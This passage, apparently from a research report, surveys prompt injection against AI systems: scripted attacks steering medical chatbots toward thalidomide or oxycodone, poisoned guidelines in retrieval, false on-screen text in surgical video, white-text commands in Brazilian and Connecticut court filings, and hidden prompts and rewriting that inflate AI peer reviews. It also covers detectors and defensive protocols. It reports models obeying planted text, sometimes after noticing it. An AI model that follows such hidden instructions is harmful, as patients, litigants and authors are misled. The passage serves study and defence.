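Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) report success rates, which Mindgard's test lacks, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. The researchers, from Asan Medical Center in Seoul and other Korean institutions, wrote twelve clinical scenarios and turned each into a scripted conversation of six turns. The patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment, receives a recommendation at the fourth turn, and then asks about safety and follow-up. The researchers ran every scenario on each of three small commercial models, three times with an attack and three times without, which produced 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

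In the attacked conversations, a program added text to the patient's request for treatment. For seven scenarios, the text used details about the patient to make a poor treatment seem reasonable, such as red ginseng for diabetes or the opioid oxycodone for a cough. For the other five, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines to support a plainly dangerous treatment, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman with nausea. An attack succeeded if the model gave an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. The researchers also checked whether the manipulated advice persisted at the sixth turn.

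| Model | Unsafe at the fourth turn | Persisted at the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 100% | 86.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.3% | 38.9% |
| All three | 94.4% | 69.4% |

Without an attack, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 3.7% of conversations, so the attack caused nearly all of the unsafe recommendations in the attacked conversations. Asan Medical Center's press release *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026) states that the manipulated advice persisted in over 80% of cases in all three models, but the paper's figure for Claude 3 Haiku is less than half that.

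The paper reports an attack success rate of 91.7% in the gravest scenarios and 93.3% in the next gravest, but the two figures appear to be swapped. It lists five scenarios in the gravest group, which makes 45 attacked conversations, but gives the result as 33 out of 36. Correcting the swap changes each rate by only 1.6 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it every time.

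The experiment cannot show which strategy works better, because the researchers used each one on different scenarios. It is also unclear whether the models obeyed instructions or accepted false evidence, because the added text contained both instructions and invented studies, and the researchers published only a redacted example to prevent misuse. Testing the invented studies alone would have separated the two explanations.

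In October 2025, Lee and colleagues ran a separate test on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then their makers' leading models. They used only the thalidomide scenario, with five runs per model, and strengthened the attack by placing hidden instructions before the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in four of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the one failure, Claude began to follow the planted text and then corrected itself. These samples show that the attack was possible but are too small to measure its success rate precisely. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 100%, at 95% confidence. All three models have since been superseded, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

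The attacker here controls software between the patient and the model, such as a malicious browser extension, whereas in the Doctronic case the attacker was the patient. Controlling that software takes far more access than typing to a chatbot. Code that can rewrite a patient's message may also be able to rewrite the answer on the screen, and a more resistant model would then offer little protection.

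Simulations with scripted patients leave out most of what happens after the model answers. A real patient might doubt the advice or ask a relative about it, and one who wanted thalidomide would still have to find someone to prescribe and dispense it. The 94.4% therefore measures unsafe advice, and the rate of injury could be much lower. Scripts can also understate the danger, because a real attacker could adjust the wording after each failure and a frightened patient might press for the treatment. No simulation can measure how often people attempt such attacks.

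The success rates may not hold for the models of late 2026 either, since GPT-6.1-Sol resisted the invented facts in the insurance claims. But those claims contained no hidden instructions or forged medical literature.

### Poisoned guidelines and the severity of harm

A medical assistant often looks up guidelines or research before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This exposes it to indirect injection. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark that covers both indirect injection and direct attacks in the user's question. Of its 9,697 items, 1,226 are attacks and the rest are harmless or borderline questions.

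The benchmark grades each answer for clinical harm on a scale from 0 to 4. It then reports two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked answers with a severity of at least 2, which means moderate harm or worse. The clinical harm event rate counts only severe harm, a grade of 3 or 4. If D is the set of attacked answers, the general formula is:

harm rate at threshold k = number of answers in D with severity ≥ k ÷ number of answers in D

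Both rates therefore measure the consequences of the answer, not simply whether the model followed the planted text. The researchers make this distinction because a model can follow the text in a fairly minor way, for instance by citing a false guideline, without recommending a dangerous dose. An answer can also be polite, well organised and full of disclaimers and still recommend something that would seriously injure the patient.

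The table gives both rates for four of the thirteen open models, without any defence. MedGemma and Meditron are models adapted for medicine.

| Model | Direct: moderate or worse | Direct: severe | Indirect: moderate or worse | Indirect: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
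| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Attacks using poisoned documents succeeded against Qwen and Llama at almost the same rate, but Llama gave severely harmful answers nearly five times as often as Qwen. Meditron did worse than both of these general models on every measure, despite its medical training.

A defence can lower the attack success rate while raising the rate of severe harm. The researchers strengthened the system prompt to give it priority over retrieved documents. In MMed-Llama-3-8B, another medical model, this reduced the attack success rate for poisoned documents from 92.2% to 82.8% but raised severe harm from 64.1% to 71.9%. In MedGemma-27B, it left attack success unchanged at 56.2% and cut severe harm from 26.6% to 10.9%. A hospital that looked only at attack success would have adopted the defence for the first model and rejected it for the second, probably wrongly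 in both cases. The figures imply only 64 of these attacks per model, so the increase in severe harm for MMed-Llama is five answers.

The absolute rates may also be too high. Another language model graded the answers, and 27.2% of its grades were in an unusable form. The benchmark counts those answers as unsafe, which can only raise the rates. The direct and indirect attacks also started from different sets of medical questions, so the gap between their rates may partly come from the questions.

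Above all, the indirect rates assume that the system has already retrieved the poisoned document. The risk from such a document in actual use is roughly:

P(harm) = P(document retrieved) × P(harm | document retrieved)

If a poisoned guideline turned up in one of every fifty relevant searches, Llama's 37.5% rate would fall to 0.75% across all those searches. An attacker can make the guideline turn up more often by writing it to closely match common questions. The operator can make it turn up less often by restricting searches to a controlled library, and may lower the 37.5% rate by weighing the guideline against other documents.

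### False statements in clinical notes, images and video

False medical text can mislead a model even when it contains no instruction. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine took real hospital discharge summaries and added one invented recommendation to each. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk for their symptoms, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarises the February 2026 study, which also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians, and put over a million prompts to nine models. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that the way a claim is written has more effect on these models than whether it is correct.

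A model may therefore treat a false claim written in the style of a clinical note as if it came from a clinician, much as it treats a planted passage that imitates its reasoning as if it were its own. The error can also be accidental, as when a tired doctor writes something wrong in a discharge summary. In either case, checking the recommendation against an independent guideline could catch the error.

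Images can carry false text as well. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four models from 2024, using instructions hidden in medical images and other inputs. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video. The researchers showed four models 100 clips of operations and endoscopies and asked questions a surgical assistant might have to answer, such as whether there was bleeding, a polyp or a forgotten gauze sponge. In some runs they added misleading text to the prompt, and in others they displayed a false message in the video. The table shows the share of correct answers.

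| Model | No attack | False text in the prompt | False message throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Brief messages reduced accuracy less. When one appeared near the beginning or end of the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only to 71% or 73%. The model also sometimes warned that the on-screen text did not match the picture.

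Missing a bleed could delay treatment, while reporting one that isn't there could prompt an unnecessary intervention. When a message denied any bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with visible bleeding fell from 100% to 77%. When a message announced bleeding in clips that had none, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Text styled like ordinary device information reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 80% to 50%, as much as a conspicuous message did. Each of these comparisons used only ten clips.

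An on-screen message that denies bleeding is false evidence. If the equipment also displays useful information on the screen, the operator cannot simply tell the model to ignore all on-screen text. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the connection between the endoscope and the model, which would be difficult. A hospital could make the attack harder still by authenticating the video, so that the model's software rejects any image altered in transit.

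The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, these assessments also went wrong, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the attack disrupts perception. The models may instead have accepted the message first and then written assessments to match it, and the written steps do not show which happened. Writing out the steps did not reliably protect the verdict either. Under attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered that of o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%.

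## Court filings with hidden instructions: Brazil and Connecticut

In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States found hidden instructions in legal filings. Lawyers and litigants had typed them in white on a white page so that human readers would not see them, but any AI system reading the document for a judge or an opponent might follow them. The false messages in the video experiment, by contrast, were visible to a surgeon. These filings contain the simplest kind of indirect prompt injection, and they come from real disputes.

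### The Parauapebas petition

A worker in Parauapebas, in the northern Brazilian state of Pará, sued an employer over three years of unregistered work and valued the claim at R$842,500.87. The employer never answered the claim or attended the hearing. On 12 May 2026 the labour court upheld part of the claim but fined the worker's two lawyers because their petition contained a line of white text. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin's article for lawyers in Mato Grosso, reproduces the line. It addressed artificial intelligence in capital letters and told it to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received.

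Brazil's labour courts have their own generative AI tool, Galileu. One regional labour court developed it, and the national council for labour courts then extended it to the others. Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* reports that Galileu reads petitions, replies and exhibits, and Marques's *Prompt injection* reports that it helps judges and their staff draft rulings. An injection that worked on Galileu could therefore slant a draft ruling.

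Lerer writes that the lawyers were attacking Galileu. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reports that the lawyers said they wanted to protect their client "from the AI itself". The wording of the command suggests that they were targeting the other side, because the defendant, not the judge, contests the petition and challenges the claimant's documents. The command makes most sense if the employer's lawyer gives the petition to a chatbot and asks for a draft defence. *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições* (Macia, 2026) describes hidden commands that exploit this use of chatbots. By contrast, a command in a São Paulo petition told any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief, which only a court can do.

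The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, nevertheless treated the Parauapebas command as an attack on the court. In the passages of the ruling that Sagin quotes, the offence is an attempt to manipulate the justice system, and it is complete once the lawyers file the document. On this reasoning it did not matter whose AI would have read the petition, so the ruling does not show that Galileu was the intended reader. The judge set the fine at half the legal maximum, partly because the employer had written no defence that the command could have weakened.

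The judge fined the two lawyers jointly 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250, and reported them to the bar. Brazil's code of civil procedure allows fines of up to 20% of a claim's value for offences against the dignity of justice, but it normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar. The judge held that this protection covers legitimate work for a client, and that a lawyer who acts as an "agent of sabotage" loses it. The client was not to blame, since only a lawyer can draft such a petition.

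Accounts of the discovery differ. Marques credits Galileu, while Lerer writes that a clerk exposed the line by changing the font colour. Sagin also describes a colour change, made after the court noticed oddities in the document's format. A later case in Salvador, Bahia, is stronger evidence that Galileu can catch such text. There the tool detected a hidden prompt and the regional labour court sanctioned the lawyer, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

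### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against an opponent who has failed to respond as required. The filing contained notes in white three-point type that instructed any AI model reviewing the filing to agree with it. The notes took up room on the page, and someone at the court noticed that the filing had more white space than Elliott's others (404 Media, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) reports that the judge, Walter Spader, noticed the space, and that the attack appears to be the first confirmed one on an American court.

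The attack had no target because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. Spader wrote, "that the attempt failed to strike a target does not excuse its impropriety". Elliott called the notes an audit that would either go unnoticed or prove that the court was using AI. This defence is weak because an audit did not need to ask the model to take a side, and a favourable answer would have proved nothing, since a model might have agreed with the motion on its merits anyway.

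Connecticut had amended its court rules a month earlier to require people to check any citations and evidence they generated with AI. The new rules did not cover hidden instructions, so Spader relied on the much older duties of good faith and candour. Elliott may continue the lawsuit but must now file on paper at the clerk's office. White text disappears when printed, so the sanction also removes the means of attack. Elliott objected that light grey text could survive printing and scanning, which is true in principle.

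| | Parauapebas | Elliott |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the hidden text | The claimant's two lawyers | The claimant, who had no lawyer |
| Target | Probably the opposing lawyer's AI; in law, the court | Any AI system reviewing the filing |
| Detection | Court staff changed the font colour | A person noticed extra white space |
| Legal ground | Good faith; offence against the dignity of justice | Good faith and candour |
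| Sanction | Fine of about R$84,250 and a report to the bar | Loss of electronic filing |

### What the failed attempts show

Neither attack is known to have changed a decision. The Parauapebas worker won part of the claim, but the employer offered no defence. The two cases provide almost no evidence of how well current models resist such text, because the employer's lawyer never used an AI to answer the petition and the Connecticut court had no AI to mislead. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This is mildly reassuring, but it was a single test, and a model's account of what influenced it may be wrong.

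The cases show that people with a stake in a decision attempt the attack, and later discoveries suggest that it is not rare. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. Luis Felipe Salomão, a judge of that court, said its systems have barriers against such fraud. In Minas Gerais, a bank's lawyers found a hidden command on all 20 pages of an opponent's appeal, instructing any chatbot asked for a summary to favour the claimant. A judge imposed a fine of about R$8,100.

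These counts include only the attempts that somebody found. They would leave out a better-hidden command that slanted a summary unnoticed, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. They may also make attackers look clumsier than they are, because clumsy attempts are the easiest to catch.

Brazil's Supreme Court found its first case in September, when its technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in an appeal. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the text was more than 400 words long, set out arguments for the lawyer's side and suggested the outcome. The lawyer admitted hiding it, and Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him R$3,242. Zanin also said he does not use AI to analyse cases. On 1 October, *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição* (Freitas and Ramalho,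 2026) reported that Moraes had fined another lawyer for a hidden command.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

White text works because a person sees the page as displayed, while most AI systems extract the characters stored in the file and discard their colour, size and position. Sagin suggests checking for it by copying all of the document's text into a plain text editor, where the hidden words appear like any others.

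Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, automated the comparison. The program first extracts the text in blocks and looks for passages that resemble a list of ten typical commands to an AI. For each suspicious block, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies, makes an image of that area, and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images. It then compares the two versions. If T is the set of words in the extracted text, O the words that OCR can read and S the words in the suspicious passages, then:

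hidden words H = T that are not in O

words flagged = words in both S and H

The method does not depend on how the attacker hid the text. Murray tested nine techniques, including tiny type, text under an image, text beyond the edge of the page and fonts that display every letter as a blank. PhantomLint caught the hidden command in all 26 test documents. It also caught all 113 hidden commands in a collection of real documents, mostly résumés and scientific papers, and raised no alarm on six documents whose commands were visible. To measure false alarms, Murray ran it on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference. It wrongly flagged three, or about 0.092%.

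The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the program works. Murray found many of the real documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, and some of those phrases are on PhantomLint's list. The conference's organisers had also reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the program found none. The papers' authors may have removed them before publication, or the program may have missed some.

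A court would have to adapt PhantomLint. Its ten phrases are in English and mostly concern reviews and job candidates. The hidden passages in the Supreme Court case consisted largely of legal argument, so a search for commands might have missed them. A court could drop the list and report every mismatch between page and text, but OCR errors would then cause more false alarms. Even at the measured false-alarm rate, a court that received 100,000 filings, 20 of them with hidden commands, would get about 92 false alarms and at most 20 true ones. That is manageable, since a clerk can settle each alarm by looking at the page, but no court should fine a lawyer on the alarm alone. The program took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, so a busy court would need several machines.

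This check cannot detect manipulation in visible text, because the extracted words and the OCR words are then the same, H is empty, and the program flags nothing. An invented precedent or a forged receipt in ordinary black type passes, as does a false rule of the kind used in the Criteria Attack. The check still has some value against such text, because it forces attackers to write where a judge or an opponent can read it and object.

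A simpler defence is to give the model only the text that OCR reads from the displayed page. The hidden line then never reaches the model, so nobody has to recognise it as a command. Sagin notes that few systems work this way, because they usually extract text directly when a file already contains it. OCR does misread some words, which could matter in a contract or a table of sums.

### Guidance for Brazilian courts

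Brazilian courts had begun to prepare before the Parauapebas ruling. In November 2025, the state court of Rondônia (TJRO) issued advice titled *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário*. According to Sagin, it recommends logs, security tests, human review and converting documents to plain text. Conversion alone would not protect against instructions hidden in white text, because it removes the colour that distinguishes them from the rest of the document.

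A week before the ruling, CIJMG, the Minas Gerais courts' research centre, published *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It advises judges to use AI for summaries and searches but never to weigh evidence or decide a case, and to read everything the AI produces. It also suggests filters that strip hidden text and a second model that checks the first. It lists image captions, references and the ends of long documents among the hiding places. Text there can be fully visible, in which case a PhantomLint-style comparison would find nothing.

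The centre also offers judges a defensive prompt, which tells the model to ignore instructions in the parties' documents and report any that it finds. The prompt also has the model draft a section condemning the party responsible and setting the fine at the maximum. This is unwise, because the centre tells judges in the same document not to delegate decisions. If a victim's complaint quotes a hidden command, a model could also mistake the complaint for the attack.

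On 9 June the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, approved a technical note on hidden commands, to be distributed to every court. The note treats the threat as no longer hypothetical. The CNJ (2026) also approved the first steps of PROSEG-IA, a security programme for judicial AI. The note is guidance, but the council left open the possibility of binding rules later.

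In July the state courts of Acre adopted both the Minas Gerais advice and a protocol from a federal appeals court, as set out in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026). Users paste the protocol into the AI system at the start of each session. Its eleven guidelines tell the model to obey only the user, treat the case file only as data, look for signs of injection and, in serious cases, withhold the draft until the user confirms. Staff can use the protocol without waiting for new software. But the same model reads the filing and applies the protocol, so an attack that misleads the model may also disable the protocol's checks.

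Binding rules already require a human to review whatever an AI system produces for a Brazilian court. Judges don't have to tell the parties that they used AI, but the court's systems must record it, according to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026). A litigant who finds hidden text in an opponent's petition may therefore have no way of knowing whether an AI read it. The court's internal records could show whether one did, and if they also included the AI's output, an auditor could rerun the AI without the hidden text and compare the results.

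## Peer review: hidden prompts and papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers in the field to review a scientific paper before publishing it. More than half of researchers now use AI tools for this, often against the rules, according to a *Nature* survey cited in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Some authors have tried to steer these tools by hiding white text in their papers, as lawyers did in court filings.

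In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The prompts, in white or tiny type, told AI tools to write a positive review or leave out weaknesses. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* reports that *Nature* found 18 such preprints. It traces the practice to a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested such a prompt as protection against harsh AI reviews.

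Researchers whose papers contained hidden prompts disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. TechRound reports that a co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the hidden text "inappropriate" and was withdrawing the paper from a conference. A co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to "lazy reviewers" who let AI do their reading. The complaint about reviewers is reasonable, but asking for praise is a poor way to catch them, because an author who gets a good review this way has no reason to report it. An author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could have asked the AI to include a harmless telltale phrase in the review, as conference organisers later did.

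ICLR, a major machine learning conference, now treats hidden instructions to AI as research misconduct. The practice has continued, and in November 2026 Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that such prompts had reached published papers. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics journal article after its authors confirmed hiding instructions for an AI reviewer, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

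### How much a hidden prompt can add

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with a short note praising the paper and asking for high scores, and with a note condemning it. For five of the models, the table shows the share of papers rated "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

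| Model | No added text | Note of praise | Note of condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The paper's abstract states that many models accept over 95% of papers without any attack. Only two of the ten did, Mistral Medium and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although two more reached 94%. An author has little to gain from attacking such lenient reviewers. Let b be the share of papers that a model accepts without an attack, and s the share of the remaining papers that the attack turns into acceptances. If the attack never turns an acceptance into a rejection, then:

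increase in acceptance = (1 − b) × s

For both GPT-5-mini and Mistral Medium, s was 100%, but the note of praise raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate by 46 percentage points and Mistral Medium's by only one. The note of condemnation is a better test of how far the added text controls a lenient model's verdict, because such a model already accepts most papers. It cut Mistral Medium's acceptance rate from 99% to 0%.

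Llama and two other open models barely reacted to either note, probably because they were poor at following even legitimate instructions rather than because they had good judgement. In 56% to 70% of their reviews, they gave scores that do not exist on the conference's scale.

A medical experiment started from the opposite baseline, an acceptance rate of 0%. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on four versions of one urology manuscript. One version had no deliberate flaws, and the other three had flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Each condition was run 30 times. White text recommending acceptance without revision raised the acceptance rate to nearly 100% in all three models. Journal Metrics (2026) reports a range of 99.2% to 100%, the lower end of which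 would correspond to 119 acceptances in 120 reviews.

Without the hidden text, Claude 3 Haiku gave the manuscript 4 out of 5 in every review but never recommended acceptance, so a baseline of 0% does not mean that the models rated it poorly. Reviewers for medical journals can ask for minor revisions instead of recommending acceptance, whereas Keuper counted even a borderline score as an acceptance. With the hidden text, Claude's average score rose from 4 to 4.99. For the same reviews, the change in acceptance makes the attack look much more powerful than the change in score does.

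The hidden text also made the models worse at finding errors. The rate at which they found every planted flaw in the methods fell from 56.3% to 25.6%, so an editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the criticisms would still have received a less useful review. A stricter prompt did not protect Claude or Gemini, which continued to recommend acceptance every time. The experiment used one manuscript and models that are now old, so it shows that hidden text can manipulate reviews but not how often it would do so today.

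One way to account for a model's baseline verdict is to push it in the opposite direction. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) did this with 180 medical manuscripts and four models available in mid-2025. If a model first recommended acceptance, the researchers hid a request for rejection in the manuscript, and vice versa. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). DeepSeek-V3 changed every verdict and Claude Opus 4 changed 57.2%. Telling the models to disregard any recommendation they found inside the manuscript lowered the overall share only to 76.8%, and the researchers concluded that a warning makes no meaningful difference.

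The results are more encouraging when separated by whether the hidden request sought acceptance or rejection. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 hidden requests asked for rejection. The warning reduced the success rate of those requests from 85.5% to 81.2%. Among the 77 requests for acceptance, success fell from 75.3% to 40.3%. Claude Opus 4 changed 15 of its 32 rejections without the warning and three with it. A warning may therefore help considerably against requests for acceptance, the kind authors would actually make, although 77 cases is a small sample. The models also did not review each unaltered manuscript a second time, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between answers.

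DeepSeek-V3 often noticed the hidden text and still followed it. After the warning, it recognised the request in 61.1% of manuscripts but changed its verdict in 99.4%.

Newer models differ widely in how susceptible they are to hidden prompts. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Each file contained a command to review the paper favourably, but a doctored font displayed it as a harmless copyright notice. Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text, as with court filings, should expose this trick. The table covers only papers that the model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the attack. Each range shows the lowest and highest result across three years' conferences.

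| Model | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 73.3–74.3% | 62.6–69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 8.8–13.3% | 0–7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 7.3–13.0% | 0.3–4.9% |

Here too, the gain depends on how many papers originally scored low. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so promoting 62.6% of those added about 8 percentage points to the share with high scores. It had scored 44.3% of the NeurIPS 2022 papers below 8, so a similar success rate added 29 points.

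GPT-5.4's resistance is good news, but the attack was a single blunt command to override earlier instructions, and Li and colleagues did not try to refine it for the models that resisted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment showed how much refinement can help an attacker against a recent model.

### What manipulated reviews cost other authors

A conference has a limited number of places, so a paper that gains one by manipulation takes it from another. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate of this harm in *Are We There Yet?*. They randomly replaced 5% of the human reviews of ICLR 2024 submissions with GPT-4o reviews steered by hidden text, then ranked the papers again. About 12% of the papers that had been in the top 30%, roughly the share the conference accepts, dropped out of that group.

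The 12% is a share of the top group, not of all submissions. In a conference with 1,000 papers, 300 would be in the top group, and 36 others would replace 36 of them. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI causes some of this change even if nobody manipulates the AI. When the researchers used ordinary AI reviews, some papers also lost their places, but fewer.

The assumption that 5% of reviews are manipulated is high for hidden prompts, because a prompt has no effect unless a reviewer uses AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. If authors hid prompts independently of who reviewed their papers, and every prompt worked, manipulating 5% of all reviews would require prompts in about 24% of submissions (0.05 ÷ 0.21). The known cases are far fewer. The simulation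 is more relevant to a method that many authors could use openly.

In the 2024 experiments, AI reviews matched the limitations that authors had disclosed in their papers 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. An author could use this for a mild form of manipulation by listing a few minor weaknesses, expecting an AI reviewer to raise them, and preparing the answers in advance. This would be hard to call cheating, because many conferences encourage authors to disclose limitations.

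### Paper laundering

Baumann and colleagues describe a more thorough version, which they call paper laundering. An author gives a language model the paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, asks for a rewrite, and submits the result without checking it or running new experiments. In the researchers' test, each rewrite took a single pass and cost about $0.25.

They laundered 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. They tested all 24 combinations of four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was a more effective rewriter than GPT-5.1 against all three reviewers.

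The rewrites added cautious words such as "may" and "suggests", and emphatic ones such as "robust" and "consistent". Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments did not support, which is closer to false evidence than to a change in style. One of the four prompts also told the rewriting model to try to break the reviewer's safeguards, so the average does not come entirely from innocent-looking edits.

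*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) separated style from substance more strictly. Its system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase the methods and analysis but had to preserve their factual content, and it could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. The system submitted the paper to an AI reviewer, revised the text in response to the criticisms, and kept the new version only if the review improved. It repeated this process for up to eight rounds.

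This raised the average score given by Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini by 1.21 points out of 10. In 75.1% of attacks, the score rose by at least one point, which the researchers counted as a success, but only some of the papers crossed the acceptance threshold. Part of the gain may come from lucky reviews, because the system kept the versions that scored best.

The most effective edits changed how the reviewer understood the contribution, for example by repositioning it against earlier work or expanding the discussion. Polishing sentences and reformatting tables had much less effect. Emphasising strengths worked reliably, while arguing against a criticism often backfired. The reviewers sometimes treated discussing a limitation as solving it.

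Rephrasing only a paper's abstract can raise its score from an AI reviewer. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reports gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The attacker did not need to know which model would review the paper. The strongest version of the attack took about five minutes and cost $1. It succeeded in about 38% of cases, and in more than half of those where the first AI review had suggested rejection.

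An injection filter cannot detect a laundered paper, because the paper contains no command or hidden text. The conference cannot compare the paper with the original draft, because it never receives that draft. It also could not punish the author under the usual rules, since conferences such as ICML allow AI help with writing. A ban on that help would also affect researchers who use it to correct their English.

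One objection is that laundering simply improves papers, and reviewers ought to reward clear writing. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewrite serves the AI reviewer's preferences and that no human checks it. Their experiment cannot fully settle the question, because they did not ask human reviewers to score the laundered papers. Humans might have raised their scores too, since Li and colleagues found that human reviewers criticise a paper's clarity more often than most AI reviewers do. But a large gain in perceived scientific contribution is hard to defend when the science is unchanged, and both Yang and colleagues and Gal report such gains.

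Human review is also unreliable. An experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 suggested that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out because reviewers have different backgrounds, whereas AI reviewers tend to make the same errors. In their data, AI scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. A rewrite that raises one model's score will therefore often raise another's, so adding more AI reviewers gives limited protection. Baumann and colleagues recommend that conferences test any AI reviewer against laundering before it influences decisions.

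### Hidden prompts that catch reviewers

Conference organisers have also used hidden prompts, to find reviewers who break the rules on AI. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned it, while Policy B allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

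In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who helped run the conference, explain how they enforced the ban. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a language model and copied the answer would usually submit the two phrases without knowing why they were there.

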